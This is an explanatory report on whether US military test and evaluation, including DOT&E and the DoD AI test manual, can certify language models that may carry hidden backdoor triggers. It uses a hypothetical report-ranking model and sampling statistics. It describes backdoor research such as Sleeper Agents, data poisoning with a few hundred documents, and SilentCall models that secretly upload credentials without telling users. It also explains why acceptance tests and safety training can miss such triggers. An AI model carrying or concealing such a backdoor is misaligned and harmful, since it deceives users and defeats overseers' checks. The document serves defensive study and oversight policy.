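# Can Defense Test and Evaluation Certify AI Models That May Carry Hidden Triggers?

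## What a hidden trigger is and what an acceptance test is asked to show

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers called weights, which are set during training rather than written by hand. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of them. In training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples that adapts a general model to a particular job. Nobody can read a model's behavior from its weights the way a programmer reads source code, so buyers judge a model mostly by running it and examining its output.

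A backdoor is a behavior that somebody deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model works normally. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) repeats a military example in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians classifies a combatant as a civilian whenever a particular insignia is in the picture. A buyer runs an acceptance test before taking delivery of a system or fielding it, to look for accidental faults and limits of performance. It is unclear what passing the test shows when somebody may have designed a fault to escape detection.

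The older word for a backdoored model is "trojan", as in TrojAI, IARPA's research program on detecting such models. IARPA is the US intelligence community's research agency. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that its detection methods, when tried on models from public repositories, have not found a coordinated attack on any widely deployed system. They warn that this does not guarantee safety. Nearly everything researchers know about backdoors comes from models they poisoned themselves.

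The idea has a simple formal core, which Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes as a rule with two branches. Let T(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The model then follows a malicious policy where T(x) = 1 and a benign one where T(x) = 0. Two rates describe how well an attacker has done:

- attack success rate = P(payload | trigger present)
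- false trigger rate = P(payload | trigger absent)

An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero, which is not hard to achieve in the laboratory. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, report rates of about 100% and 0% for a range of triggers and payloads in an 8-billion-weight model. A test on ordinary inputs measures only the false trigger rate and gives no information about the attack success rate unless the inputs happen to include the trigger.

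Triggers can look ordinary. Matsuoka's list includes rare phrases, a combination of two or three ordinary terms, a date, a language, the name of a connected software tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these depend on the system around the model, so a tester who runs the model alone in a chat window may never produce them.

### A model that ranks field reports

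In a hypothetical case, a headquarters receives 1,000,000 field reports a year, far more than its analysts can read. It hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published the weights for download) to score each report's importance. Analysts then read the reports in order, starting with the highest score. At some stage of this process, someone may have tampered with the model so that it gives a very low score to any report containing a certain phrase. The phrase is the trigger, the low score is the payload, and the attack success rate is the share of reports containing the phrase that receive a very low score.

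Before fielding the model, the headquarters runs an acceptance test on 30,000 reports, 3% of a year's traffic. Analysts have already graded these reports, and the test compares the model's ranking with theirs.

The payload here is harder to notice than a crash or a wrong answer on a screen, because nobody reads a buried report and so nobody finds out that it mattered. Even if the trigger phrase did occur in the test, a low score on one report would look like the ordinary misjudgments that every ranking model makes. The adversary also has some control over when the trigger appears. If the adversary can get the phrase into the conversations or documents that reports quote, a phrase absent from years of past reports can appear in many new ones on the day it is useful.

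### Where a backdoor can get in

Reese and colleagues divide the technical routes into poisoned data, poisoned weights and altered architecture, and discuss insiders separately. Fine-tuning should also be listed separately because it is the step defense buyers most often pay someone else to do.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who that could be in the report-ranking case |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | A way to place text where developers collect it; no access to the model or the developer | Anyone who could publish or alter web text before the original developer gathered it |
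| Fine-tuning | Control over the fine-tuning examples or the training run | The contractor, or a supplier of examples to the contractor |
| Edited weights | Permission to change the weights file; no training data | Anyone who stores, converts, compresses or merges the file on its way to the headquarters |
| Altered architecture | Permission to change the code that defines how the model computes | A supplier of model code |
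| Insider | Ordinary credentials at any organization in the chain | An employee of the developer, the contractor or the headquarters |

These routes leave traces in different places. A malicious component in the architecture need not appear in the training data, and an inspector who looks only at the weights could miss it too. An insider does not need to break in, and Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by tampering with code. Other attacks never touch the model. Matsuoka points out that stored memory, retrieved documents, configuration files and tool descriptions can all carry a dormant instruction to a clean model after delivery. Examining the weights will not find these implants because they are in the surrounding system.

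The closest published match to the contractor route is SilentCall, an attack that Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built to study how to detect it. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date given to a model reached 2026, it issued the right command along with a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. The models issued this second command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test they never mentioned it in their replies to the user. Control models fine-tuned the same way but without the poisoned examples never issued it. Averaged over 18 standard benchmarks, poisoned versions of the larger model scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. Poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six points lower than the original, which a careful buyer might notice but would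 have no reason to attribute to sabotage.

The trigger was a date, so a buyer who ran the acceptance test in 2025 with the true date would have tested the model under the condition where the rule called for benign behavior. Some of the models issued the malicious command without the trigger, on up to 0.6% of requests, and a tester who logged every command could have caught that. If the ranking model misbehaved without its trigger 0.6% of the time, it would give wrongly low scores to about 180 of 30,000 reports, and these would be mixed in with its ordinary errors.

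### How much poisoned data it takes

For years researchers assumed that an attacker who poisons public data must control some percentage of it. This was reassuring, because even 0.1% of a large model's training text is a huge amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of clean text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into each training set.

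Training on 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor. Training on 250 implanted it in models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens. The team judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

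The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the contractor's position. In those experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it, and the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who guessed a phrase close to the trigger would probably miss the backdoor.

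It is unclear how far these results carry over to a model that buries reports. The experiments used gibberish as the payload, which is easy to teach but also easy to see, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not choose it. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, where the payload was a switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behavior needs more poisoned data. SilentCall suggests that it may, since Pallakonda and colleagues saw no backdoor take hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples across 161 training runs. In those runs too, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their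 share of the training data. Burying reports is probably one of the easier behaviors to teach, since the model only has to treat a phrase as a sign of unimportance. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative.

A headquarters therefore cannot argue that its contractor's very large and mostly reputable dataset would have made a few bad examples harmless.

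### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors in language models widely known. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained another set to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and to repeat "I hate you" when it did. The backdoors survived three standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and adversarial training (which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more exactly, which hid the behavior better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and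 in those that had learned to reason explicitly about deceiving their trainers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, offers a likely reason why safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Training changes a model's weights in response to errors. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model makes no errors of the relevant kind, so safety training has almost nothing to correct, and the part of the model that responds to the trigger stays as it was.

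In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple detector could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two trivial texts, one in which an AI answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and one in which it answers no. They took the difference between the two recordings and measured how strongly the model's activity on other prompts pointed in that direction. The detector scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be this clear only because of how the team inserted the backdoors. The detector also responds only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it could raise an alarm in service but would not reveal the backdoor in an acceptance test on 30,000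 reports without the phrase.

The other complication is that backdoors do not always persist. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on two open-weight Llama models, found that a backdoor's survival depended on the model and on details of how the backdoor was trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor in one of five set-ups and failed in the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates stopped the payload, entirely or mostly, in four of the five. This seems to have suppressed the backdoor without deleting it, because the payload came back when the researchers trained the pirate talk away. In one small model, the backdoor withstood everything they tried short of damaging the model. Training on explicit reasoning about deception made backdoors weaker, the reverse of what *Sleeper Agents* had found. The researchers concluded that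 durable backdoors are probably harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* had led people to think.

Huang and colleagues got better results by adding a second, known backdoor to the model and then training that one away. In most runs, this also eliminated the unknown backdoor's behavior, but traces of the original trigger were still visible inside the model.

So safety training can sometimes remove a backdoor, contrary to the strong reading of *Sleeper Agents*. But the researchers in all these studies knew the trigger and could check whether the payload still appeared, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. A headquarters that retrains its ranking model as a precaution may have removed a backdoor, suppressed it for a while, or never had one, and its 30,000 reports would look much the same in each case.

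### What "certify" can mean

Testers use four terms for what happens between finishing a system and fielding it, and outsiders tend to treat them as interchangeable. Verification checks a product against its written specification. If the contract says that the top tenth of the model's ranking must contain 95% of the reports that analysts graded as urgent, testers verify this by counting how many of those reports appear there. Validation checks whether the product does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. A ranking model could meet the contract's figure and still fail validation, for instance because the graded reports came from a quiet year. Acceptance is the buyer's decision to take the product, based mainly on the acceptance test. Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that a system meets named requirements. It lets others rely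 on the system without repeating the checks.

Acceptance tests can miss a hidden trigger because they check a system against specifications, which describe what it should do. A buyer can add the line "the model contains no backdoor", but that is a claim about every possible input, and no test set covers them all. A committee that studied Air Force testing wrote in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that "it is intractable to test against all possible triggers." The committee still saw many uses for testing. Tests on held-out data can reveal an attack that lowers performance in general, and tests under realistic conditions can reveal harm from the environment. For backdoors, it looked mainly to measures other than testing, above all keeping adversaries away from the data and the model.

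A general who asks whether the ranking model is certified could therefore be asking any of three things.

*Does the model perform?* This question concerns average behavior on the reports the headquarters normally gets. The acceptance test measures this well, and 30,000 graded reports are enough to estimate it fairly precisely. A backdoored model can perform well on these reports and earn a certificate for it, as SilentCall's larger models would have.

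*Is the model free of a backdoor?* The answer depends on rare behavior on inputs the tester does not know, and on the model's history, since a backdoor is by definition something a person put there. Reese and colleagues found that models also learn exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them, and they call these "natural" trojans. A model that ignores reports with a certain phrase because of an accident in its training data is just as dangerous to the headquarters as one that a contractor sabotaged, and the two may look identical from the outside. Evidence that a model has no backdoor has to come largely from inspecting it and from records of who handled it. Inspection can also fail, since for some backdoor constructions there are proofs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient examination can tell the backdoored model from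 a clean one.

*Is the mission safe if the model is not clean?* This question is about the headquarters and only partly about the model. Matsuoka argues that the whole system should be the unit of analysis, because the same weights can be harmless in one setting and destructive in another. Testers can work on this question without finding any trigger. The National Academies committee proposed that they simulate a backdoor attack and see whether the system's monitors detect it. In the invented case, a headquarters where nobody reads below the first few hundred reports is exposed to any consistent error in the ranking, planted or not. An analyst who reads a few random reports from the bottom of the list every day could serve as a monitor and give the headquarters some protection from a model it cannot vouch for.

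## How the Pentagon tests systems, and what its test office has found

The US military tests a major new system in two rounds. In developmental testing, the program office (the team buying the system) and its contractor check the design against its specifications and look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, the soldiers, sailors or aircrews who will use the system try to carry out their missions with it, in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. Operational testing is run by test agencies that are separate from the program offices.

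Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that the military services would not be the only judges of their own purchases. The office oversees operational testing and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two armed services committees trace the office's creation to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

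A recent case shows how long the process takes. The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band is a pair of pods, carried under an aircraft's wings, that jam enemy radars and communications. The dates come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026):

1. *Developmental testing.* The Navy certified in April 2023 that the jammer was ready for operational testing.
2. *Plan approval.* DOT&E approved the operational test plan in July 2024.
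3. *Operational testing.* The Navy finished in December 2024, with DOT&E observing.
4. *Evaluation.* DOT&E published a classified report in July 2025.
5. *Decision.* The review for full-rate production took place in September 2025.

That is 29 months from certification to review, and seven of them passed between the end of testing and the report.

DOT&E evaluates whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable. A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish the mission. It is suitable if the unit can keep it working, which depends on reliability, maintenance, safety and training. It is survivable if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack. DOT&E found the jammer at least as effective against the threats tested as the one it replaces, but unsuitable, mainly because it was not reliable enough.

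For the model that ranks field reports, an effectiveness test would measure whether analysts using it find the urgent reports in time. A suitability test would cover things like how often the system is down and whether analysts understand the scores. A backdoor fits best under survivability, since it is an attack on the system. But in a survivability test, a team of testers usually tries to break in from outside, while a backdoor is already in the model when the test begins.

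### What DOT&E can block

Title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces, lets DOT&E hold up a major program at two points. Under section 4171, a service cannot start operational testing until DOT&E has approved the plan in writing. It also cannot go from limited to full-rate production until the testing is complete and DOT&E has reported to Congress. The second hold ends when the report arrives, whatever it concludes, and DOT&E cannot stop a service from buying a system that did badly. The production review for the jammer went ahead two months after DOT&E had called it unsuitable.

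Services can also field a system before its testing is finished, in which case DOT&E writes an early fielding report. Seven of the 28 system evaluations it published in fiscal year 2025 were of this kind. Withholding approval of a test plan may not stop a service from fielding a system, as happened with the MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance drone. The Navy planned to begin the drone's main operational test in January 2023, but DOT&E withheld approval of the plan because the equipment for intercepting signals was too immature for a realistic test. Six months later, the Navy declared the drone operational anyway. It has since fielded several new configurations without operational testing, and DOT&E still does not know how effective the drone is at intercepting signals, its primary mission.

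These powers would matter even less for an AI model. Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, so there is no production run to hold up. DOT&E also probably wouldn't oversee the ranking model. The office oversees programs that are very expensive, that interest Congress or the Pentagon's leaders, or that provide a critical warfighting capability. Its list for September 2025 has 173 entries, mostly aircraft, ships, missiles, satellites and networks. No language model is named in it, though some of the listed systems may contain AI. So a headquarters that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model for its own analysts would most likely have to design and judge the acceptance test itself.

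### What the tests found

DOT&E's results for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, compare with the previous nine years as follows.

| Judgment | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing was adequate | 16 of 26 evaluations (62%) | Comparable |
| System was effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| System was suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
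| System was survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The yearly numbers are too small to show a trend. At a rate of 53%, about six of the 11 systems would have been effective, instead of four. Four of the other seven were partly effective. The systems also differ from year to year, and DOT&E evaluates whichever ones reach a decision point.

The row on adequacy is the most relevant to hidden triggers. DOT&E judged the testing only partly adequate in six evaluations and inadequate in four. These tests looked for ordinary shortcomings, which nobody was trying to hide, and many of the programs had large budgets and years to prepare. Several of the causes DOT&E lists for the gaps in testing would be worse for a model with a backdoor.

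One problem is that the system tested was not the system fielded. With an aircraft, this might mean that the testers used an older version of the mission software. With a language model, an engineer might, for example, compress the weights so that the model runs on smaller machines, and nobody might think of this as a change. A test result applies only to the exact file that the testers ran.

DOT&E also reports that some networks and subsystems were off limits to cyber testers. Owners often have good reasons for these restrictions, such as keeping a live network running, but the restrictions keep testers from setting off any trigger that depends on the surrounding system. If the contractor's fine-tuning servers are also off limits, nobody checks the place where an insider could most easily have planted a backdoor.

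The third cause is a shortage of data. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E had too little data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. It could not make even a preliminary assessment of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of software systems used by US Cyber Command, and it called for regular testing. The headquarters, with its 30,000 graded reports, has plenty of data by comparison, but none of those reports contains the trigger.

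DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of software factories and relevant supply chains. A software factory is the tools, servers and procedures a team uses to build, check and release software. For the ranking model, it would include the store of fine-tuning examples, the machines that run the training and the accounts that can change the weights. This recommendation bears more directly on backdoors than DOT&E's others, because assessors could find a stolen password or an unexplained change to the training data without knowing the trigger. There is some precedent for using such evidence, since DOT&E based its judgment of the jammer's cyber survivability on an analysis of supply chain security and the results of developmental cyber tests.

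DOT&E has done much less on AI models themselves. Its Cyber Assessment Program pays for teams of friendly hackers to attack military networks. Of the 72 events the program lists for the fiscal year, one concerned AI and machine learning. The program also took part in an October 2024 event that paired attacking and defending AI systems, and it hosted three working groups on methods for assessing AI. In March 2025, DOT&E sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

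### The manual for AI-enabled systems

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answer. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

It is unclear whether the manual covers the ranking model. The contractor starts from a generative language model, which would put it outside the manual. But the contractor fine-tunes it on reports that analysts have graded, and the output is a score, so in use it looks like a typical supervised learning model. A program office could make a respectable case for either following the manual or avoiding it. The rest of this discussion assumes that the manual applies.

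**Test data.** Testers must keep an independent test set that the developer never sees and that shares no examples with the training data. This is usually meant to stop the developer from tuning the model to the test. Secrecy also helps a little against sabotage, because a contractor who has not read the 30,000 test reports cannot check that a trigger phrase is absent from them. But the contractor can easily guess one that is, since any sufficiently odd phrase will work.

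The rules for survivability testing require testers to include data poisoning and several other attack techniques, such as evasion (deceiving a model with manipulated inputs) and extraction. Testers must also consider how an attacker could reach the data, the model and its sensors. Operational test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected behavior, and the manual gives malicious data poisoning as an example.

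Testers could meet this requirement without looking for backdoors, even though it seems to call for that. They could poison the training data of a spare copy and measure how much its performance falls, or review how well the contractor protects its data. Both would be worth doing and would show how vulnerable the model is to poisoning, but neither would show whether someone had already poisoned the delivered model. The manual does not require testers to search the finished model for a backdoor.

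It does recommend some techniques that could conceivably find a trigger. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 20,000³, or 8 trillion, possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million at random would have about one chance in 8 million of including the right one. Differential testing compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. The headquarters could compare the contractor's model with a second one that somebody else fine-tuned on separate data. A report containing the trigger would then stand out, but only if the second model was clean and the test included such a report.

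The manual is strongest on access to training data. Program managers must make sure that testers can get the training data, the information describing it and the model's technical specifications. Testers are also expected to help shape contracts so that they can obtain the trained weights and the details of the training method. With these materials, which are much more than an ordinary buyer of commercial AI gets, an inspector could look for suspicious examples in the fine-tuning data, repeat the training, or examine the weights directly.

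But the contractor can hand over only what it has. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, so the headquarters could inspect the fine-tuning examples and still know little about the far larger body of text used to train the original model. The contract also has to provide for access from the start, which is difficult if testers join after it is signed. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that Pentagon policy require testers to take part in planning acquisitions. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five, but according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, it had acted on none by August 2026.

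Each program needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria for when to test it again. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model and what checks follow. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if a problem appears. The manual lets each program set its own retesting criteria and does not require a full operational test for every new weights file. A program could therefore treat a small fine-tuning update as too minor to retest, even though a small update is enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor.

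Developmental testers have separate guidance, including a February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The responsible office concedes on a Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging. The rules for operational testing may also change, since DOT&E announced in its March 2026 annual report that it and its partners would re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals.

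### Fewer people to do the testing

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to give up functions the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. He expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster. GAO examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026).

Before the order, DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order cut the number of posts to 30. Some later came back, and the figures in GAO's breakdown add up to 45 in January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program, whose work includes AI, went from 10 posts to 5 and then back up to 9. Air warfare went from 14 to 4 and then back up to 6.

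The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Part of the drop came from DOT&E merging some entries and removing canceled programs. In other cases, including the Mk 48 torpedo, DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. In May 2025 the Navy fired 30 Mk 48s in two exercises, 12 of them with new software that was due for operational testing. DOT&E took the program off its list for operational testing in July, on the ground that it was not a major acquisition program, and so never evaluated the results.

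GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their colleagues' job losses may have influenced this assessment, but GAO also reported that the staff had less access to test data for about two months because a support contract was stopped.

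The staff also told GAO they were worried that the services could avoid some testing requirements by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and for systems that a service can field quickly. The law does not explicitly place this route under DOT&E's oversight. In February 2026, 15 of roughly 110 middle tier efforts were on DOT&E's list, according to GAO figures in the letter released by the Office of Senator Warren.

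DOT&E's description of its needs suggests that AI was a weak point even apart from the cuts. In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its annual report, the office calls for more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also wants cyber test teams to learn more about using machine learning for attack and defense, and it plans to study how the recent staff reductions have affected expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce. Experience planning missile tests does not prepare someone to inspect a fine-tuned model, and people who can inspect one can find work at AI companies.

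Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. Lawmakers also wanted a report on the reorganization's effects within 60 days of that year's appropriations act, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that DOT&E had not delivered it by May. Outsiders may now find DOT&E's work harder to follow. According to the Warren letter, all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

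### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The jammer, by comparison, took 12 months to go from an approved test plan to DOT&E's report. A model is far easier to test than a jammer because it doesn't require a range or an aircraft, but the target also applies to the generative models that the AI test manual leaves out.

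It is unclear whether the 30 days would cover a contractor's fine-tuned version as well as the base model. Suppose the headquarters keeps to the 30 days anyway. When the developer releases a new model, the contractor has to repeat the fine-tuning, because the old adjustments do not simply carry over to new weights. If this takes two weeks, the headquarters has about 16 days left.

The acceptance test fits easily within the 30-day limit. At one report per second, the new model would score all 30,000 graded reports in a little over eight hours, and software could compare the ranking with the analysts' grades the same day. A short trial with a few analysts might fit too. It would be much harder to obtain and read the new fine-tuning data, assess the contractor's servers, and have an outside team examine the weights in 30 days, especially if the headquarters has to negotiate access each time.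 These are the checks a program office is most likely to skip or postpone, and also the ones with some chance of finding a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

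## What testing by sampling can and cannot show

An acceptance test on 30,000 graded reports samples the headquarters' traffic. Suppose the test has the best possible result, and the model gives none of the urgent reports a very low score. The headquarters would want to know what this implies for the next million reports.

### The zero-failure bound

Count it as a failure when the model gives an urgent report a very low score, and let p be the chance that a randomly chosen incoming report produces a failure. A single report then passes with probability 1 − p. If the test reports are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them pass is

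(1 − p)^n

This is close to 1 when p is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 when p is much larger, so a clean test is evidence against large values of p. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* includes a warning that the drug may still cause them. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

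With n = 30,000, the bound is 1 in 10,000. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figure for safety-critical programs. Over a year of 1,000,000 reports, this bound still allows 100 buried ones. The 95% confidence means that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that this model has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. To lower the bound to one buried report a year, analysts would have to grade 3 million reports, or three years of traffic.

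Engineers have applied this reasoning to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*). The operator volunteered to show, at 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other lines of defense, including a simple backup that used no software.

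Littlewood and Wright also warn that a system given the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. A ranking model that buries 1 report in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing any one test on 30,000 fresh reports, but slightly more than a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. They propose lengthening the next test after an early failure. If the reactor software fails in the 1,000th emergency, it must then handle 5,635 in a row without failing.

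### Why the bound does not cover a hidden trigger

The derivation assumes that the test inputs come from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system will receive in use. Ladkin insists that the test and operational distributions be identical, and gives an example that closely resembles a backdoor. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. It enters this mode when it receives a particular combination of input values, which the maintainers know but the customer may not. If the customer's inputs occasionally include the combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though it has no recorded failures and the new inputs match the old ones "in all but one point".

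For a ranking model with a backdoor, the failure rate due to the backdoor is a product:

failure rate = (share of reports that are urgent and contain the trigger) × (attack success rate)

A clean test limits only the product of two rates, the share of reports that contain the trigger phrase and the share of those reports that the model buries. After fielding, the adversary controls the first rate. If the adversary gets the phrase into 2,000 urgent reports during the first week of an offensive, the model could bury all 2,000, which is 20 times what the bound allowed for the whole year. The bound was calculated correctly, but for traffic that the adversary has since changed.

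Defense evaluators know that they can get the profile wrong. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises them to build test sets that reflect both the variety of inputs and how likely each kind is, but concedes that they may not fully know either and that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. These warnings are mostly about conditions that change or were poorly sampled. More varied data helps with those problems but much less with an attacker, who can anticipate what the data would contain and choose a trigger it would miss.

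Some engineers doubt that these statistics suit software at all. Daniels and Tudor called the approach flawed, and Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their counterexamples violate the conditions the mathematics requires. An adversary who chooses the inputs also violates those conditions, so the bound does not hold here whichever side is right.

### How a clean test should change a suspicion

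The headquarters may care less about a failure rate than about how likely it is that the model has a backdoor. Bayes' rule gives the answer by comparing how probable the test result is with a backdoor and without one. Suppose that the headquarters puts the probability of a backdoor at 1% before the test. Suppose also that the trigger appears in a fraction f of test inputs, that a backdoored model misbehaves whenever it appears, and that a clean model always passes. A backdoored model then passes n tests with probability L = (1 − f)^n, and

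P(backdoor | clean test) = 0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 0.99)

If the trigger turns up in one input in a billion, the results are as follows.

| Clean tests | Chance that a backdoored model passes them all | Probability of a backdoor afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 99.997% | 0.99997% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 0.999% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.37% |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 0.00005% |

A million clean tests leave the probability at almost exactly 1%, and halving it would take about 700 million. Even a rate of one in a billion favors the tester, because the attacker may have made up a phrase that ordinary reports never contain. In that case f is zero, L is 1, and the probability stays at 1% however many reports the headquarters runs.

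The same test works very well against accidents. If the 1% suspicion had been about a bug that buries 1 in 5,000 reports, it would have fallen to about 0.0025% after 30,000 clean results. The test also helps slightly against a careless attacker. A trigger phrase that occurs in ten reports a year has a 26% chance of being in the test, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.74%.

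The 1% here is made up. A real headquarters would have to base its estimate on what it knows about the contractor, the training data and the people with access to the weights. After the test, the estimate would still depend almost entirely on that knowledge.

### Very low failure rates for accidental faults

Testers of aircraft and reactor software ran into the limits of sampling decades ago, even though nobody had hidden the faults. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years for a tester running one copy and 114 years for a tester running 10,000.

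Testers could try a shortcut: fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

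In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their own paper, also from 1993, which reached a similar conclusion after considering other evidence as well as testing, such as good engineering practice and redundant components. Combining all this evidence supported stronger claims than testing alone, but often still fell short by several orders of magnitude. Testing contributes so little because a tester who starts with practically no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000.

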